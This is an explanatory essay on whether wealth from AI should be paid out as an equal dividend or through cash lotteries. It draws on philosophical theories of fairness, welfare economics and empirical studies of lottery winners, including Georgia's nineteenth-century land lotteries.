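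For AI money, the difficulty is choosing the weights. The earlier example gave each displaced worker five tickets and everyone else one, but Broome's theory doesn't determine whether the right number is five, two or fifty. The theory does suggest a simpler way to use whatever number a government chooses, because money can be paid in proportion to claims. With the weights in the example, the government could pay each displaced worker about $3,730 and everyone else $746, their average winnings in the weighted lottery. Under the lottery, more than 99% of displaced workers would get nothing in a given year.

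For repeated draws, Gerard Vong has criticised Broome's account for judging each draw separately, and argues that a fair lottery has to take the whole series into account. Le Blevennec (2023) responds to Vong in *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries*. In the AI example, if the population stayed the same and the fifty annual draws were independent, about 430,000 people would win a million dollars at least twice, while some 318 million would never win. Barring past winners from later draws would prevent repeat wins. It would raise each person's chance of winning at least once only from about 5.1% to 5.2%, but it is hard to see what claim a past winner would have to a second prize.

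Whether a draw is suitable may depend on why the good is scarce. Hersch and Rowe, in *Lotteries, Queues, and Bottlenecks*, recommend lotteries when there will never be enough for everyone, and queues when everyone can eventually have it. Grants of $10,000 would reach the whole population in about ten years, so they suit a queue, and either a draw or people's ages could set the order.

The people who design an AI lottery create the scarcity themselves by choosing the size of the prize, whereas doctors do not choose how many kidneys are available. If each prize were $1 million, most people would die before their turn came, which seems to justify a lottery. But this argument takes the size of the prize as given, and that choice is what most needs defending.

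### Chosen and unchosen luck

In 1981, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished two kinds of luck. Option luck is how a deliberate gamble turns out, as when someone buys shares and they fall. Brute luck is the outcome of a risk that a person did not choose to run, such as being hit by a meteorite. To people who think this distinction matters, inequality from fair and voluntary gambles is acceptable in a way that inequality from brute luck is not.

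The draw in the AI example would impose brute luck, because everyone would get a ticket in place of a dividend without having agreed to the exchange. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes a similar point about patients who need a kidney. It would be unreasonable to expect them to stay out of the draw, so the loser suffers bad brute luck, and the draw is justified but still leaves an injustice. A government can prevent that injustice when it distributes money, though nobody can prevent it in the kidney case.

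A government could also make the gamble voluntary by letting each person choose between the $1,045 and a ticket. The money that ticket-holders gave up would pay for the prizes. If a third of the population chose tickets, there would be about 117,000 prizes. The odds would still be 1 in 957, however many people entered, because each entrant would add $1,045 to the pot.

Letting people sell their tickets would have much the same effect, because anyone who wanted a certain sum could sell. A firm that bought a million tickets could expect to win about 1,045 prizes, give or take about 30, and could therefore pay close to $1,045 for each ticket with little risk.

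The voluntary version answers most of the objection from brute luck, because a loser who had turned down the dividend would have a much weaker complaint. But children could not choose for themselves, and someone who needed $5,000 by Friday might take the ticket out of desperation. The winners' children would also inherit money that other children had no chance to gamble for. The scheme would amount to a universal dividend plus an optional lottery with unusually good terms, since according to Boyle, half or more of the money spent on Lotto tickets is not paid out as prizes.

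Dworkin's distinction does not matter to people who judge a distribution only by its pattern. *Justice and Bad Luck*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls their principles end-result principles, which one can apply without knowing how the distribution came about. They would consider only the result, 350,000 new millionaires and 334 million people with nothing from the fund, and not whether the draw was honest or the tickets optional.

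### Running a society by lot

Barbara Goodwin's *Justice by Lottery* (1992) defends lotteries on a much larger scale. It imagines a society called Aleatoria, which assigns jobs, incomes and homes by lot and redraws them every few years. The idea is that people seldom deserve the positions they hold, and that the redraws stop anyone from keeping a good position or being stuck in a bad one. Jorge Luis Borges had already imagined something similar in a story about Babylon, and *Life, chance & life chances* (Daston, 2008) opens with its narrator, who has been both a proconsul and a slave.

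The case for Aleatoria depends on the redraws, which a lottery with one-off prizes of $1 million would lack. Winners would keep the money, and 95% of people would never win. An AI lottery could instead rotate its winners by paying each of them an income for a limited time. At $50,000 per person, $350 billion a year would support 7 million people at once. If each of them kept the income for five years, a population of 335 million would need about 240 years for everyone to have a turn, so most people would still never receive it.

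In its notes on an episode with Stone, the radio programme Philosophy Talk says that a draft lottery seems a good way to stop well-connected people from escaping military service, but that setting people's tax rates by lot seems absurdly unjust.

A cash lottery is closer to the tax case than it looks. Suppose the government paid everyone the $1,045 dividend, taxed all of it back, and gave the proceeds to 350,000 people chosen at random. Everyone would end up with the same amount of money as under the lottery. A defender could reply that a random tax takes something away, while someone who doesn't win a lottery is no worse off than before, but this assumes that the money did not already belong to the losers.

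The fairness of the draw depends a good deal on whether people have claims to AI wealth. If a billionaire gave away money to which nobody else had a claim, Broome's theory would give no reason to object to a lottery. But most arguments for taxing AI wealth or taking it into public ownership rest on the premise that the public is entitled to a share. Anyone who justifies collecting the money by an equal entitlement will find it hard to ignore that entitlement when paying the money out.

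### The argument that luck already decides

Another defence of the lottery compares it with how wealth from AI is distributed now. Whether someone becomes rich from AI depends heavily on where they were born, which company hired them, and when they or their parents bought shares. Nobody deserves to have been born near a technology hub or to have joined the right firm a few years early. If luck already decides who gets the money, the argument goes, it would be better to hold an open lottery that gives everyone the same odds.

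In Saunders's account of natural lotteries, if manna falls from the sky and nobody can predict where, a rule of finders keepers is as fair as a formal draw and easier to run. But if the manna is visibly falling towards one person's land, the neighbour can reasonably reject the rule and ask for a draw. Saunders uses this comparison to argue against allocating school places by distance, a rule that sounds neutral but predictably favours wealthy families, who can buy houses near good schools.

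Americans own shares so unequally that anyone can predict which households will gain most when AI companies become more valuable. Saunders would also reject the reply that everyone had an equal chance of being born into one of those households. That reply resembles the economist John Harsanyi's thought experiment, in which people choose a society as if they were equally likely to be anyone in it. Saunders, following Stone, points out that by this reasoning even a discriminatory rule gives everyone the same chance, so justice would provide no reason to hold a lottery. Saunders's example is a school that always admits a white child over an equally qualified black child. The school cannot justify its rule to the black child by saying that the odds were even before birth, because real people already have a skin colour and a birthplace and can reasonably reject a rule that works against them.

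There is a good case that an open draw would be fairer than the present distribution, provided that everyone affected can enter. In a draw for Americans alone, people's chances would still depend largely on where they were born. If all eight billion people could enter for the same 350,000 prizes, each would have a chance of about 1 in 23,000.

Some early employees of AI companies accepted low pay in return for shares that might have become worthless, and some investors lost money on other firms first. On Dworkin's distinction, part of their gains came from a risk they chose rather than from brute luck. But people without savings, or in countries with no AI industry, never had the chance to take that risk. This supports taxing the gains heavily, though perhaps not taking all of them.

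The larger weakness is that the argument compares the lottery only with the status quo. If people should not be rich or poor because of luck they did nothing to bring about, an equal dividend follows more directly than a lottery, because it removes luck from the payment. Extra payments to people with the worst luck may follow more directly still. If a shareholder complains that lottery winners did nothing to earn $1 million, one can reply that people who inherited AI shares did nothing to earn them either, but that reply doesn't answer someone who wants to send everyone $1,045.

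## Is an equal chance worth as much as an equal share?

A ticket in the million-dollar lottery has the same expected value as the $1,045 dividend, but the lottery leaves people far less equal, and most people would benefit less from a tiny chance of a fortune than from a modest guaranteed sum. Economists have studied both differences and identified the main exception, which arises when a small sum is too little to buy anything useful.

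### Two people and one prize

John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about what is good for a whole society uses utility, a number that represents how much a person prefers one outcome to another. In the standard theory of rational choice, people value a gamble at its expected utility, the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that every individual and society as a whole follow this theory, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Harsanyi showed that the value of any option to society must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. This seems to support utilitarianism, but *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* describes a standard objection, that the utility numbers may not measure well-being.

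Peter Diamond replied in 1967 with an example that Epstein and Segal retell in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (1992). A government has one indivisible good that would benefit Ann and Bob equally. It could give the good to Ann or toss a coin. Under Harsanyi's theory, the two policies rank equally, because either way one person gets the good and the other does not. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance.

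The disagreement is about an assumption called the independence axiom, which implies that if society is indifferent between two outcomes, it is also indifferent between either one and a gamble between them. Anyone who sides with Diamond has to reject the axiom for society, even if they accept it for individuals.

Diamond's intuition is much older than the theory. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. Epstein and Segal quote the judge at Holmes's trial, who held that the crew should have chosen the victims by lot.

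Diamond's coin toss gives Ann and Bob equal prospects (ex ante equality), but it leaves them as unequal in what they end up with (ex post) as giving the good to Ann would. An equal dividend makes people equal in both respects, so neither Diamond's argument nor Broome's gives a reason to prefer a lottery when the good is money.

In *Nonlinear social welfare functions* (1975), Harsanyi disputed that a government's draw is fairer than the "great biological lottery" that gives people their genes and circumstances. Few people would think it fairer to shuffle everyone's genes at random by genetic engineering. Epstein and Segal agree that the shuffle would not be fairer, but for a different reason. If we imagine people before birth, nature has already given each of them a chance, and a second draw adds nothing. Their theory does not settle when to start counting chances. This leaves room for the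 argument, which Saunders rejects, that today's shareholders won a fair draw at birth.

### Counting both kinds of equality

The economist Marc Fleurbaey argues that judging prospects alone can lead to strange conclusions. In *Assessing risky social situations* (2009; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2010), he imagines a change in the climate that will either help people near the poles and harm people near the equator, or do the reverse. Either way, the world will become much more unequal. But if each person is as likely to gain as to lose, nobody's expected well-being falls, so the change counts as harmless on a purely ex ante measure, which considers only people's prospects. The AI lottery has the same structure, since nobody knows who will win but everybody knows the result will be very unequal.

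Ex post measures have a different problem. Suppose a prize adds 4 units of well-being if either Ann or Bob gets all of it, and 2 units each if they split it. An ex post measure can account for inequality by averaging the square roots of their units and squaring the result. This gives the amount that, if each person had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. If Ann has 4 and Bob has 0, the result is 1, so a society with this much aversion to inequality would consider it just as good for each of them to have 1.

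An ex ante measure applies this formula to each person's expected number of units. The usual ex post measure averages the square roots across all possible outcomes and then squares the average. Fleurbaey's measure calculates the equal amount for each possible outcome and then averages those amounts.

| Option | Ex ante | Usual ex post | Fleurbaey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gets 4 and Bob gets 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
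| A coin toss decides which of them gets 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Each gets 2 for certain | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A coin toss decides whether both get 4 or both get 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

In the last row, Ann and Bob end up equal whatever happens, and both are indifferent between the gamble and a certain 2, but the usual ex post measure still values the gamble lower. Fleurbaey's measure follows their preferences when a risk creates no inequality, and otherwise takes the inequality into account.

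Diamond's coin toss scores no higher than the gift to Ann on Fleurbaey's measure, since the first two rows both score 1. Fleurbaey assumes that any value in a fair draw is already part of each person's well-being, and leaves a fuller treatment to later work. Other economists have proposed averaging an ex ante score and an ex post score. With equal weights, the gift to Ann would score 1, the coin toss 1.5 and the equal split 2, a ranking that probably matches most people's intuitions. Fleurbaey objects that an average has the faults of both measures.

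For money, the choice between these measures matters less than it may seem, because none of them ranks a coin toss for the prize above an equal split. Only the ex ante measure ranks the two equally, and that tie holds only if half the prize does half as much good as all of it.

### Asking for another toss

Anyone who values equal chances also has to explain why one toss is enough. *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) gave the best-known version of this puzzle, which *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) retells. A mother has one treat and two children, Abby and Ben, and prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child outright. Abby wins. Ben points out that his mother is now about to give Abby the treat outright, so by her own reasoning she should toss again. She tells him that he has had his chance.

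Her answer makes sense if past chances count. Bradley and Stefánsson calculate in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that if the mother tosses again whenever Ben loses the first toss, his overall chance of getting the treat is three-quarters and Abby's is one-quarter, so the second toss would remove the equal chances that justified the first.

Governments may find it harder than the mother did to stay firm. In an example from Epstein and Segal, two people toss a coin for an indivisible health benefit worth 10 units of utility, and the government promises to divide two units of money equally between them. One unit of money is worth 2 units of utility to either person, and two are worth 3. The government scores each outcome by multiplying the two people's utilities, which penalises inequality. If it keeps its promise after the toss, the winner has 12 and the loser 2, a score of 24.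 If it gives all the money to the loser instead, they have 10 and 3, a score of 30. A government that judged the situation afresh would therefore break its promise. Epstein and Segal argue that it should keep the promise because the loser had an equal chance beforehand.

In an AI lottery, the equivalent temptation would be to tax the winners heavily once everyone could see who they were. If people expected this, the prize would be worth less to them than the advertised $1 million.

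Andreoni and colleagues tested how strongly people favor equal chances after learning more about the draw. Students at the University of California, San Diego divided lottery tickets between two poor Kenyan families, one of which would receive a $10 donation. A computer had already allocated ten of the twenty tickets, often unevenly, and the student allocated the other ten. If the computer had given eight tickets to one family and two to the other, the student could equalize their chances by giving two to the first and eight to the second. Some students then learned that the winning ticket was among the ten they had allocated, and were unexpectedly allowed to change their allocation.

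Most commonly, in 44.3% of cases, students first equalised the families' overall chances, then split their own ten tickets five and five after learning that the winning ticket was one of theirs. In only 17.2% of cases did they equalise the overall chances and keep them equal. Suppose the computer gave all ten of its tickets to family A and the student gave all ten to family B. If the student changes to five each whenever the winning ticket is one of the student's own, family A's chance rises from 50% to 75%. Students who switched usually said they were being fair both times.

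Andreoni and colleagues conclude that a society of such people might adopt a policy to equalise opportunity, then undermine it by consensus once winners and losers emerged. The experiment offers only modest support for this, because the stakes were small and the students were still dividing chances when they changed their minds. A million-dollar lottery would put much more pressure on its organisers.

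### What an extra dollar is worth

Equality aside, an equal payment usually does more good than a lottery because each extra dollar adds less to a person's well-being than the one before (diminishing marginal utility). A common model of this is logarithmic utility, in which well-being rises with the natural logarithm of yearly spending. Doubling someone's spending then always adds about 0.69 units of well-being, whether from $25,000 to $50,000 or from $500,000 to $1 million.

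Someone who earns and spends $50,000 a year could spend $51,045 with the dividend, which adds ln(51,045/50,000), or about 0.0207 units. A $1 million prize, all spent in one year, would add ln(1,050,000/50,000), or about 3.04 units. The chance of winning is 1 in 957, so the ticket is worth about 0.0032 units. The dividend is worth about 6.5 times as much.

Few winners would spend everything in a year. If they spread the prize over twenty years without interest, they would spend $100,000 a year instead of $50,000. That adds 0.69 units a year, or 13.9 in all, and makes the ticket worth about 0.0145 units. The dividend is still worth 1.4 times as much. The ticket is worth the same as a certain payment of about $160 if the winner would spend the prize at once, and about $730 if the winner would spread it out.

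Smaller prizes lose much less.

| Prize | Value of a ticket if spent in one year | Value if spread over twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| $1,045 (the dividend) | 0.0207 | 0.0209 |
| $10,000 | 0.0190 | 0.0208 |
| $100,000 | 0.0115 | 0.0199 |
| $1 million | 0.0032 | 0.0145 |

Under a lottery with $10,000 prizes, this person would lose at most about 8% of the dividend's benefit, and almost none of it if winners spread the money. By this measure, the objection to a lottery applies mostly to very large prizes.

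Poorer people lose more from the million-dollar lottery. For someone who lives on $10,000 a year, the dividend is worth about 0.099 units. The ticket is worth 0.0048 if the winner spends the prize in one year and 0.037 if they spend it over twenty, so the dividend is worth about 21 or 2.7 times as much, respectively. For someone who already spends $1 million a year, the dividend is worth only 1.4 times as much as the ticket, even if a winner would spend the whole prize at once.

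These numbers assume that a logarithm describes how quickly extra money loses its value. If money lost its value faster, the lottery would do worse. If an extra dollar were always worth the same, the ticket and the dividend would tie. The lottery never does better as long as each extra dollar is worth less than the last, because the draw takes $1,045 from people who would use it for ordinary expenses and gives it to people who already have a great deal.

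Bradley and Stefánsson offer a possible way around this. To explain Diamond's preference, they suggest that a 50% chance of a good may be worth more than half as much as the good itself. They do not apply the idea to cash prizes, but if it held for a 1 in 957 chance of one, the standard calculation would undervalue the ticket. The chance would have to be worth at least 1.4 times its proportional value for the ticket to match the dividend, or 6.5 times if the winner spent the money at once. Critics such as Henning, who doubt that a chance has any value beyond the prize it might bring, would reject either adjustment.

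### When a small sum buys nothing

The calculation assumes that money is useful in any amount. Suppose instead that a hundred people are due $100 each and that a productive asset, such as a grain mill, costs $10,000. After an equal split nobody can buy a mill, but if they draw lots for the whole $10,000, the winner can.

Whether the draw is better depends on what the mill earns. Suppose each person lives on $5,000 a year and a mill would bring its owner an extra $2,000 a year for twenty years. With logarithmic utility, spending the $100 is worth about 0.020 units, while a 1 in 100 chance of owning the mill is worth about 0.067, more than three times as much. This is a threshold effect, in which money helps much more once it passes a certain amount.

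Economists first used ideas like this to explain why people gamble. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage (1948) asked why the same person buys insurance to avoid risk and also buys lottery tickets, which add it. They proposed a utility curve that flattens, then steepens, then flattens again. The steep stretch might represent the move from one social class to a higher one, where extra money matters more because it changes a person's way of life.

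Ng (1965), in *Why do People Buy Lottery Tickets?*, gave a simpler reason to gamble. Some purchases are indivisible, and a gamble offers a chance to afford one. Suppose someone with $20,000 and logarithmic utility is indifferent between buying a $10,000 van and keeping the cash. The van is then worth 0.693 units of utility to them. Now they bet $5,000 on a fair coin toss. If they win, they buy the van and have $15,000 left. If they lose, they have $15,000 and no van. Either way, having $5,000 less for other spending lowers their utility by 0.288 units, but they gain an even chance of the van, worth 0.347. The bet is worth making even though this person dislikes risk in everything else.

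The economist Larry Jones later worked out a similar argument in *indivisibilities and lotteries* but set it aside when he found that Ng had already published the idea. In Jones's account, people gamble to "jump across" the indivisibility, for instance to retire or buy a holiday home. The very poor and the very rich do not gamble, because the poor could not afford the purchase even after a win and the rich can afford it anyway.

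A lottery is only one way to get past a threshold, and borrowing is another. Crossley, Low and Smith describe the debate over whether borrowing removes the need to gamble in *Do consumers gamble to convexify?* (2016). Bailey, Olson and Wonnacott argued in 1980 that people who can borrow have no rational need to gamble for a large purchase. Hartley and Farrell replied in 2002 that gambling can still make sense when loans charge more interest than savings earn, or when people cannot get a loan.

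The AI dividend arrives every year, which makes these alternatives much easier than they would be with a single $100:

- **Saving.** Someone who saved every $1,045 payment could buy a $10,000 asset after ten years.
- **Borrowing.** At 8% interest, the same payments would repay a $10,000 loan over twenty years, if a lender trusted the dividend to continue. Alaska's dividend, which fell by 60% in a single year, suggests that lenders might be cautious.
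- **Pooling.** Ten neighbours could put their dividends together, buy one asset a year and draw lots for the order. Each would wait five and a half years on average, and nobody would wait longer than if they had saved alone. The early winners would have to keep paying in.

The hundred people could also buy the mill together and share its earnings. Each would then receive $20 a year for twenty years, which is worth about 0.080 units. That is more than the 0.067 from the draw because joint ownership avoids the threshold and the risk. It suits a mill or a solar farm better than a van that one person needs every morning.

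The argument for a draw is strongest when the payment comes only once, people cannot borrow and they cannot easily share the asset. Experiments with cash grants in poor countries have tested how often large payments help more than small ones. Even there, the argument supports prizes about as large as the threshold, and a $1 million prize is 100 times the price of the $10,000 asset.

Crossley and colleagues also found signs that some people gamble to get past thresholds. They used a British household survey to compare lottery wins with other windfalls, mainly inheritances. Among households that probably had trouble borrowing, a lottery win raised purchases of durable goods five times as much as another windfall of the same size. Households with easier access to credit responded similarly to both. Crossley and colleagues infer that people who have trouble borrowing are more likely to buy lottery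 tickets when they are close to making a large purchase. A compulsory lottery would lose this advantage, since most of its winners would not be planning such a purchase.

### Who gets to choose the risk

People who receive a dividend can still gamble it. Any 957 of them could each put in $1,045 and draw lots for a $1 million prize, which would be the same gamble as the AI lottery. People who receive a compulsory ticket can turn it into a dividend only by selling it, if the rules allow that.

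A defender of the lottery could reply that private gambling is a poor substitute, because commercial lotteries keep a large part of the money and the law may forbid neighbours from running their own. This is a good reason for a government to offer an optional fair draw, but it does not justify making everyone take part. The defender could also reply that some people would benefit from a lump sum but would never manage to save for one or choose to gamble for one. A compulsory draw would help a few of these people and take the dividend from the rest. Letting people take several years of dividends at once would help more of them.

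Even an optional draw may not settle the question. Fleurbaey doubts that bad option luck is simply the gambler's own responsibility, since a person controls which gamble they take but not how it turns out. On that view, someone who gave up the dividend for a ticket and lost would still have some claim to help.

Even if tickets were easy to sell at a fair price, a compulsory lottery would be worse for people who do nothing. Someone who never fills in a form would still have $1,045 under the dividend, but under the lottery they would have only a ticket, and 956 out of 957 tickets would pay nothing in any given year.

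## What happened to people who won large sums?

The best defence of a cash lottery is that a large sum can transform a life in a way that $1,045 cannot. Rich people tend to live longer, and their children do better at school, but the cause may be talents or upbringing that also made them rich. Lottery prizes help to isolate the effect of money, because a winner's talents and upbringing did not cause the win. Economists have followed thousands of winners through tax, hospital and school records to see what the money changed.

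### What winners can show

People who buy more tickets win more often, and they may differ from other people in many ways, so a simple comparison of winners with everyone else would be misleading. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, dealt with this by comparing Swedish players who had the same chance of a large prize. They used three lotteries:

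- **Savings accounts.** Some Swedish banks offered accounts that entered their owners in regular draws instead of paying interest. The economists mostly compared people who had won the same number of fixed prizes in the same draw, since only luck determined how large those prizes were.
- **Subscription tickets.** In a monthly lottery that raised money for the Social Democratic Party, they matched each large winner with up to 100 non-winners of the same age and sex who held the same number of tickets.
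- **Scratch cards.** Some winners appeared on a morning television show, where they drew a second ticket that set the size of their prize. The economists compared people who had reached the show in the same year under the same prize rules.

Players may still differ from people who never play. After adjusting for age and sex, Cesarini and colleagues found that the Swedish players had similar incomes to the general population, though players in two of the three lotteries had less education. About half of all Swedes held one of the savings accounts in the late 1980s, so the savings-account sample probably includes many people who would never buy a scratch card.

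Generalising from a few winners to a whole society is harder. The million-dollar lottery in the example would create about 3.5 million winners in ten years, or 1% of the population, which might be enough to change wages and house prices for everyone else. Its losers would also miss a dividend of $1,045 every year, whereas people who lose an ordinary lottery lose only the price of a ticket.

### Most winners keep working

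The Swedish study measured how a prize changed people's earnings. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2024) did the same with US tax records in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*. They compared winners' earnings before and after the win, and used people who won in later years to estimate what would have changed without the prize.

| | Sweden | United States |
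|---|---|---|
| People studied | About 201,000 players aged 21 to 64 | 90,731 winners aged 21 to 64 |
| Prizes | Mostly under $1,400, but nearly 1,500 of $140,000 or more | At least $30,000, with a median of $44,000 per adult after tax |
| Fall in yearly earnings per $100,000 won | About $1,100 for the winner | About $2,300 for the household |

In Sweden, a prize of 1 million kronor (about $140,000) reduced the winner's yearly earnings by about 5.5% of the average. Earnings fell almost immediately and stayed lower for more than ten years. The drop came mainly from shorter hours, about 1.3 fewer a week, while the share of winners with a job fell by about 2 percentage points. Winners were no more likely than other players to change employer or occupation. Their spouses also cut back, but by less.

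American winners responded more strongly than European winners. They earned about $3,800 a year less than they otherwise would have, a fall of around 11%. Households in the poorest quarter reduced their earnings by $1,300 a year for each $100,000 won, and those in the richest quarter by $3,100. Golosov and colleagues found that European estimates are smaller even on comparable measures, and they warn against using one country's results to predict another's. The American figures are therefore the better guide for an American AI lottery.

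According to *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), a review written with AI in mind, between 85% and 89% of winners in several Swedish and American studies kept working. One of the American studies covered prizes that averaged $7.2 million. Many Swedish winners took a few weeks of unpaid leave at a time or reduced their hours. These winners had jobs they could keep, which might not be true in an economy where AI had replaced most work.

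A large prize might also let people start businesses, one of the main hopes for a draw. But in the Swedish results, a prize of 1 million kronor reduced income from self-employment by 7.7% of the average, a larger proportional fall than for wages. Several earlier studies of windfalls had instead found that extra wealth helps people become self-employed. The effect may depend on how easily people can already borrow, which would fit the threshold argument, but the Swedish results don't support assuming that a million-dollar prize would produce many entrepreneurs.

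### Spending, health and happiness

Winners do not usually spend the money quickly. In *Wealth, Health, and Child Development*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2016) tracked the household wealth of Swedish winners for ten years. By the end of the year they won, households' wealth had risen by more than 60% of the prize, and they drew the money down gradually over the following years. American winners also saved most of their prizes.

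This supports the higher of the earlier estimates of a $1 million ticket's value, about $730, which assumed that winners would spread the money over twenty years. That value is still well below the $1,045 dividend.

Cesarini and colleagues found that lottery prizes had almost no effect on mortality among Swedish players. Among Swedes in general, an extra 1 million kronor of wealth is associated with a 2.8 percentage point lower risk of dying within ten years. The lottery estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect even one-sixth as large. Winners went to hospital about as often as others and may have used slightly less medication for anxiety and sleep problems.

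Winners' children did no better at school, and their cognitive and other skills were about the same. They went to hospital more often in the years after the win, though they may have been less likely to be obese at around 18. Health care and schooling were already widely available in Sweden, and a prize could matter more where parents have to pay for both. *Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior*, another Swedish study by Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, found that prizes did not significantly change winners' risk of a criminal conviction.

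Money can affect family size where people feel unable to afford children. In Taiwan, winners of more than NT$1 million (roughly US$30,000) went on to have 21% more children, according to *The Effect of Financial Resources on Fertility* (2022). The increase came mostly from previously childless couples and from households with fewer resources. Swedish prizes had no detectable effect on how many children women had.

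The clearest lasting benefit of winning is greater life satisfaction. In a 2020 study, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed Swedish players 5 to 22 years after a draw and found that large winners were more satisfied with their lives than matched players who had not won large prizes. The difference showed no sign of fading over more than a decade, and much of it seemed to come from winners' satisfaction with their finances. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were smaller.

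### Does winning ruin people?

Many people believe that lottery winners lose everything. Fortune (2016) reported that nearly a third of winners declare bankruptcy, a figure it credited to the Certified Financial Planner Board of Standards. If that were true of the AI lottery, more than 100,000 of each year's 350,000 winners would go bankrupt.

*The Ticket to Easy Street* (Hankins, Hoekstra and Skiba, 2008) linked winners of a Florida lottery between 1993 and 2002 to bankruptcy records. Almost 2,000 of them went bankrupt within five years of winning, according to Vanderbilt University (2009), where Skiba taught. That was 5% to 6% of the roughly 35,000 winners in the sample, most of whom had won prizes too small to change their lives much.

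The more useful comparison is between large and small winners. In their published 2011 version, Hankins and colleagues found that prizes of $50,000 to $150,000 postponed bankruptcy but did not prevent it. Large winners who later went bankrupt had about the same net assets and unsecured debt as small winners who did. If large windfalls ruined people, large winners should have gone bankrupt more often than small winners, but they found no lasting difference in bankruptcy rates.

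The Florida result also suggests that a prize may not rescue people in financial trouble. For some winners, $100,000 apparently covered the shortfall for a few years without changing its cause. A million dollars might work better because it could pay off the debts and leave a large income, but the Florida prizes were too small to test this. Some winners do meet with disaster, and newspapers write about them, but the Swedish and American records show that such cases are unusual among people with prizes of the sizes studied.

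### Georgia's land lotteries

The closest precedent for the AI lottery comes from the US state of Georgia, which gave away almost three-quarters of its land by lot in the early nineteenth century. Almost every eligible man entered, and the prizes were productive assets that a winner could farm or sell.

Georgia turned to lotteries because of corruption. In 1795 its legislature passed the Yazoo Act, which sold almost 60% of what is now Alabama and Mississippi to four companies for $500,000. The companies and their allies had won the contract with bribes, according to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Land Lottery System*. A newly elected legislature repealed the act in early 1796, and state officials burned it.

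By then speculators had resold much of the land. The ABA Journal reports that on the day of the repeal, one company sold 11 million acres for eight times what it had paid. Many of the later buyers knew nothing of the scandal and refused to give up their land. In 1810 the Supreme Court ruled that the repeal had unconstitutionally broken a contract. Congress settled the matter in 1814 with $5 million from land sales, according to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Yazoo Land Fraud*.

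Georgia held its first land lottery in 1805. Bleakley and Ferrie (2013) write in *Up from Poverty* that the state chose a lottery largely because it was so transparent. This is an example of Stone's argument for lotteries, since officials who cannot choose who gets the land cannot sell favorable treatment.

The 1832 lottery distributed land in the northwest of the state, in parcels of 160 acres. It worked as follows:

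1. Each county listed the people entitled to enter. Any white man aged 18 or over who had lived in Georgia for three years got one draw, and a man with a wife or young children got two. Widows, orphans and some others could also enter. About 98% of eligible men registered.
2. Officials wrote a name on a slip of paper for each draw, which made about 85,000 slips, and put them in a drum.
3. They put 18,309 slips naming parcels of land in a second drum, and added more than 66,000 blanks so that both drums held the same number.
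4. After mixing the drums, they drew one slip from each at a time. A name drawn with a parcel won it, and a name drawn with a blank won nothing.

Each draw therefore had a little more than a one in five chance of winning. A winner paid an $18 fee to claim the land and could sell it immediately, without visiting it.

The draw was largely honest, and the open procedure made the few later cases of corruption easy to detect. But the land belonged to the Cherokee, who fought their eviction in the courts until 1838, when the authorities expelled them in the forced march known as the Trail of Tears. The state also barred Native Americans, enslaved people and free people of colour from entering the lottery. Fair odds among the entrants did not justify the entry rules or how the state acquired the land.

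### What the winners kept

Bleakley and Ferrie used the 1850 census, taken eighteen years after the draw, to identify 14,306 men who would have been eligible, because each had a child born in Georgia in the three years before the draw. They matched 1,758 of these men by name to a published list of winners and compared them with the others.

On average, winners were about $700 richer than losers, roughly the median wealth at the time and about five years' pay for an unskilled labourer. But the poorest third of winners were as poor as the poorest third of losers. The lottery had mainly moved men from the middle of the distribution to the top, so inequality was greater among winners than among losers.

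Eighteen years later, poverty was as common among the winners as among the losers, even though a typical prize was worth enough to turn a landless labourer into the owner of an average farm. If a threshold effect had kept men poor because they could not afford a farm, the prize should have helped the poorest winners most. Bleakley and Ferrie think that people differed in their ability to hold on to wealth, perhaps because some were less patient, took reckless risks or lacked the skill to run a farm, but they did not observe these traits directly. Some winners may also have sold their land cheaply while the Cherokee were still contesting the eviction.

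The comparison also counted only land and enslaved people as wealth in 1850, so it missed money that winners had spent or put elsewhere. Matching by name must have counted some winners as losers, which would make the measured gap smaller than the true one. The census did not record wealth before the draw, so nobody can tell which individual poor men became rich. *Gender gaps in frontier entrepreneurship* (2022) reviews research on the Georgia draws and gives a much lower estimate, that winning in 1832 added about $200 to a man's wealth by 1850.

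The benefits did not last into the next generation. *Shocking Behavior* (Bleakley and Ferrie, 2016) followed the families through the censuses up to 1880. Winners had slightly more children than losers but were no more likely to send them to school. The sons of winners were no wealthier in 1860 or 1870, and in 1880 they had no better jobs and were no more literate. The grandchildren were also no more likely to read or go to school. An even split of the fathers' extra wealth would have left each son about $140 richer in 1870, and Bleakley and Ferrie could rule out a gain of that size under reasonable assumptions about interest.

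Together with the Swedish results for children, this is evidence that one large payment would not change a family's prospects for generations. But Georgia in the 1830s was very different from a rich modern country, and the men who received land there had no index funds to invest in.

### The neighbours of winners

A prize can also affect people who did not win it. The Dutch Postcode Lottery picks a postcode at random and pays everyone there who has a ticket, so some households on a winning street receive thousands of euros while others get nothing. In a 2011 study of these streets, Peter Kuhn and three other economists found that people without tickets who lived next door to winners bought more cars than people without tickets elsewhere. Seeing a neighbour's new car seems to have made them want one.

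Economists have found in Canadian data that the larger a person's lottery win, the more their close neighbours borrowed and the more of them later went bankrupt. The neighbours appear to borrow to keep up with the winner's visible spending, and some take on debts they cannot repay.

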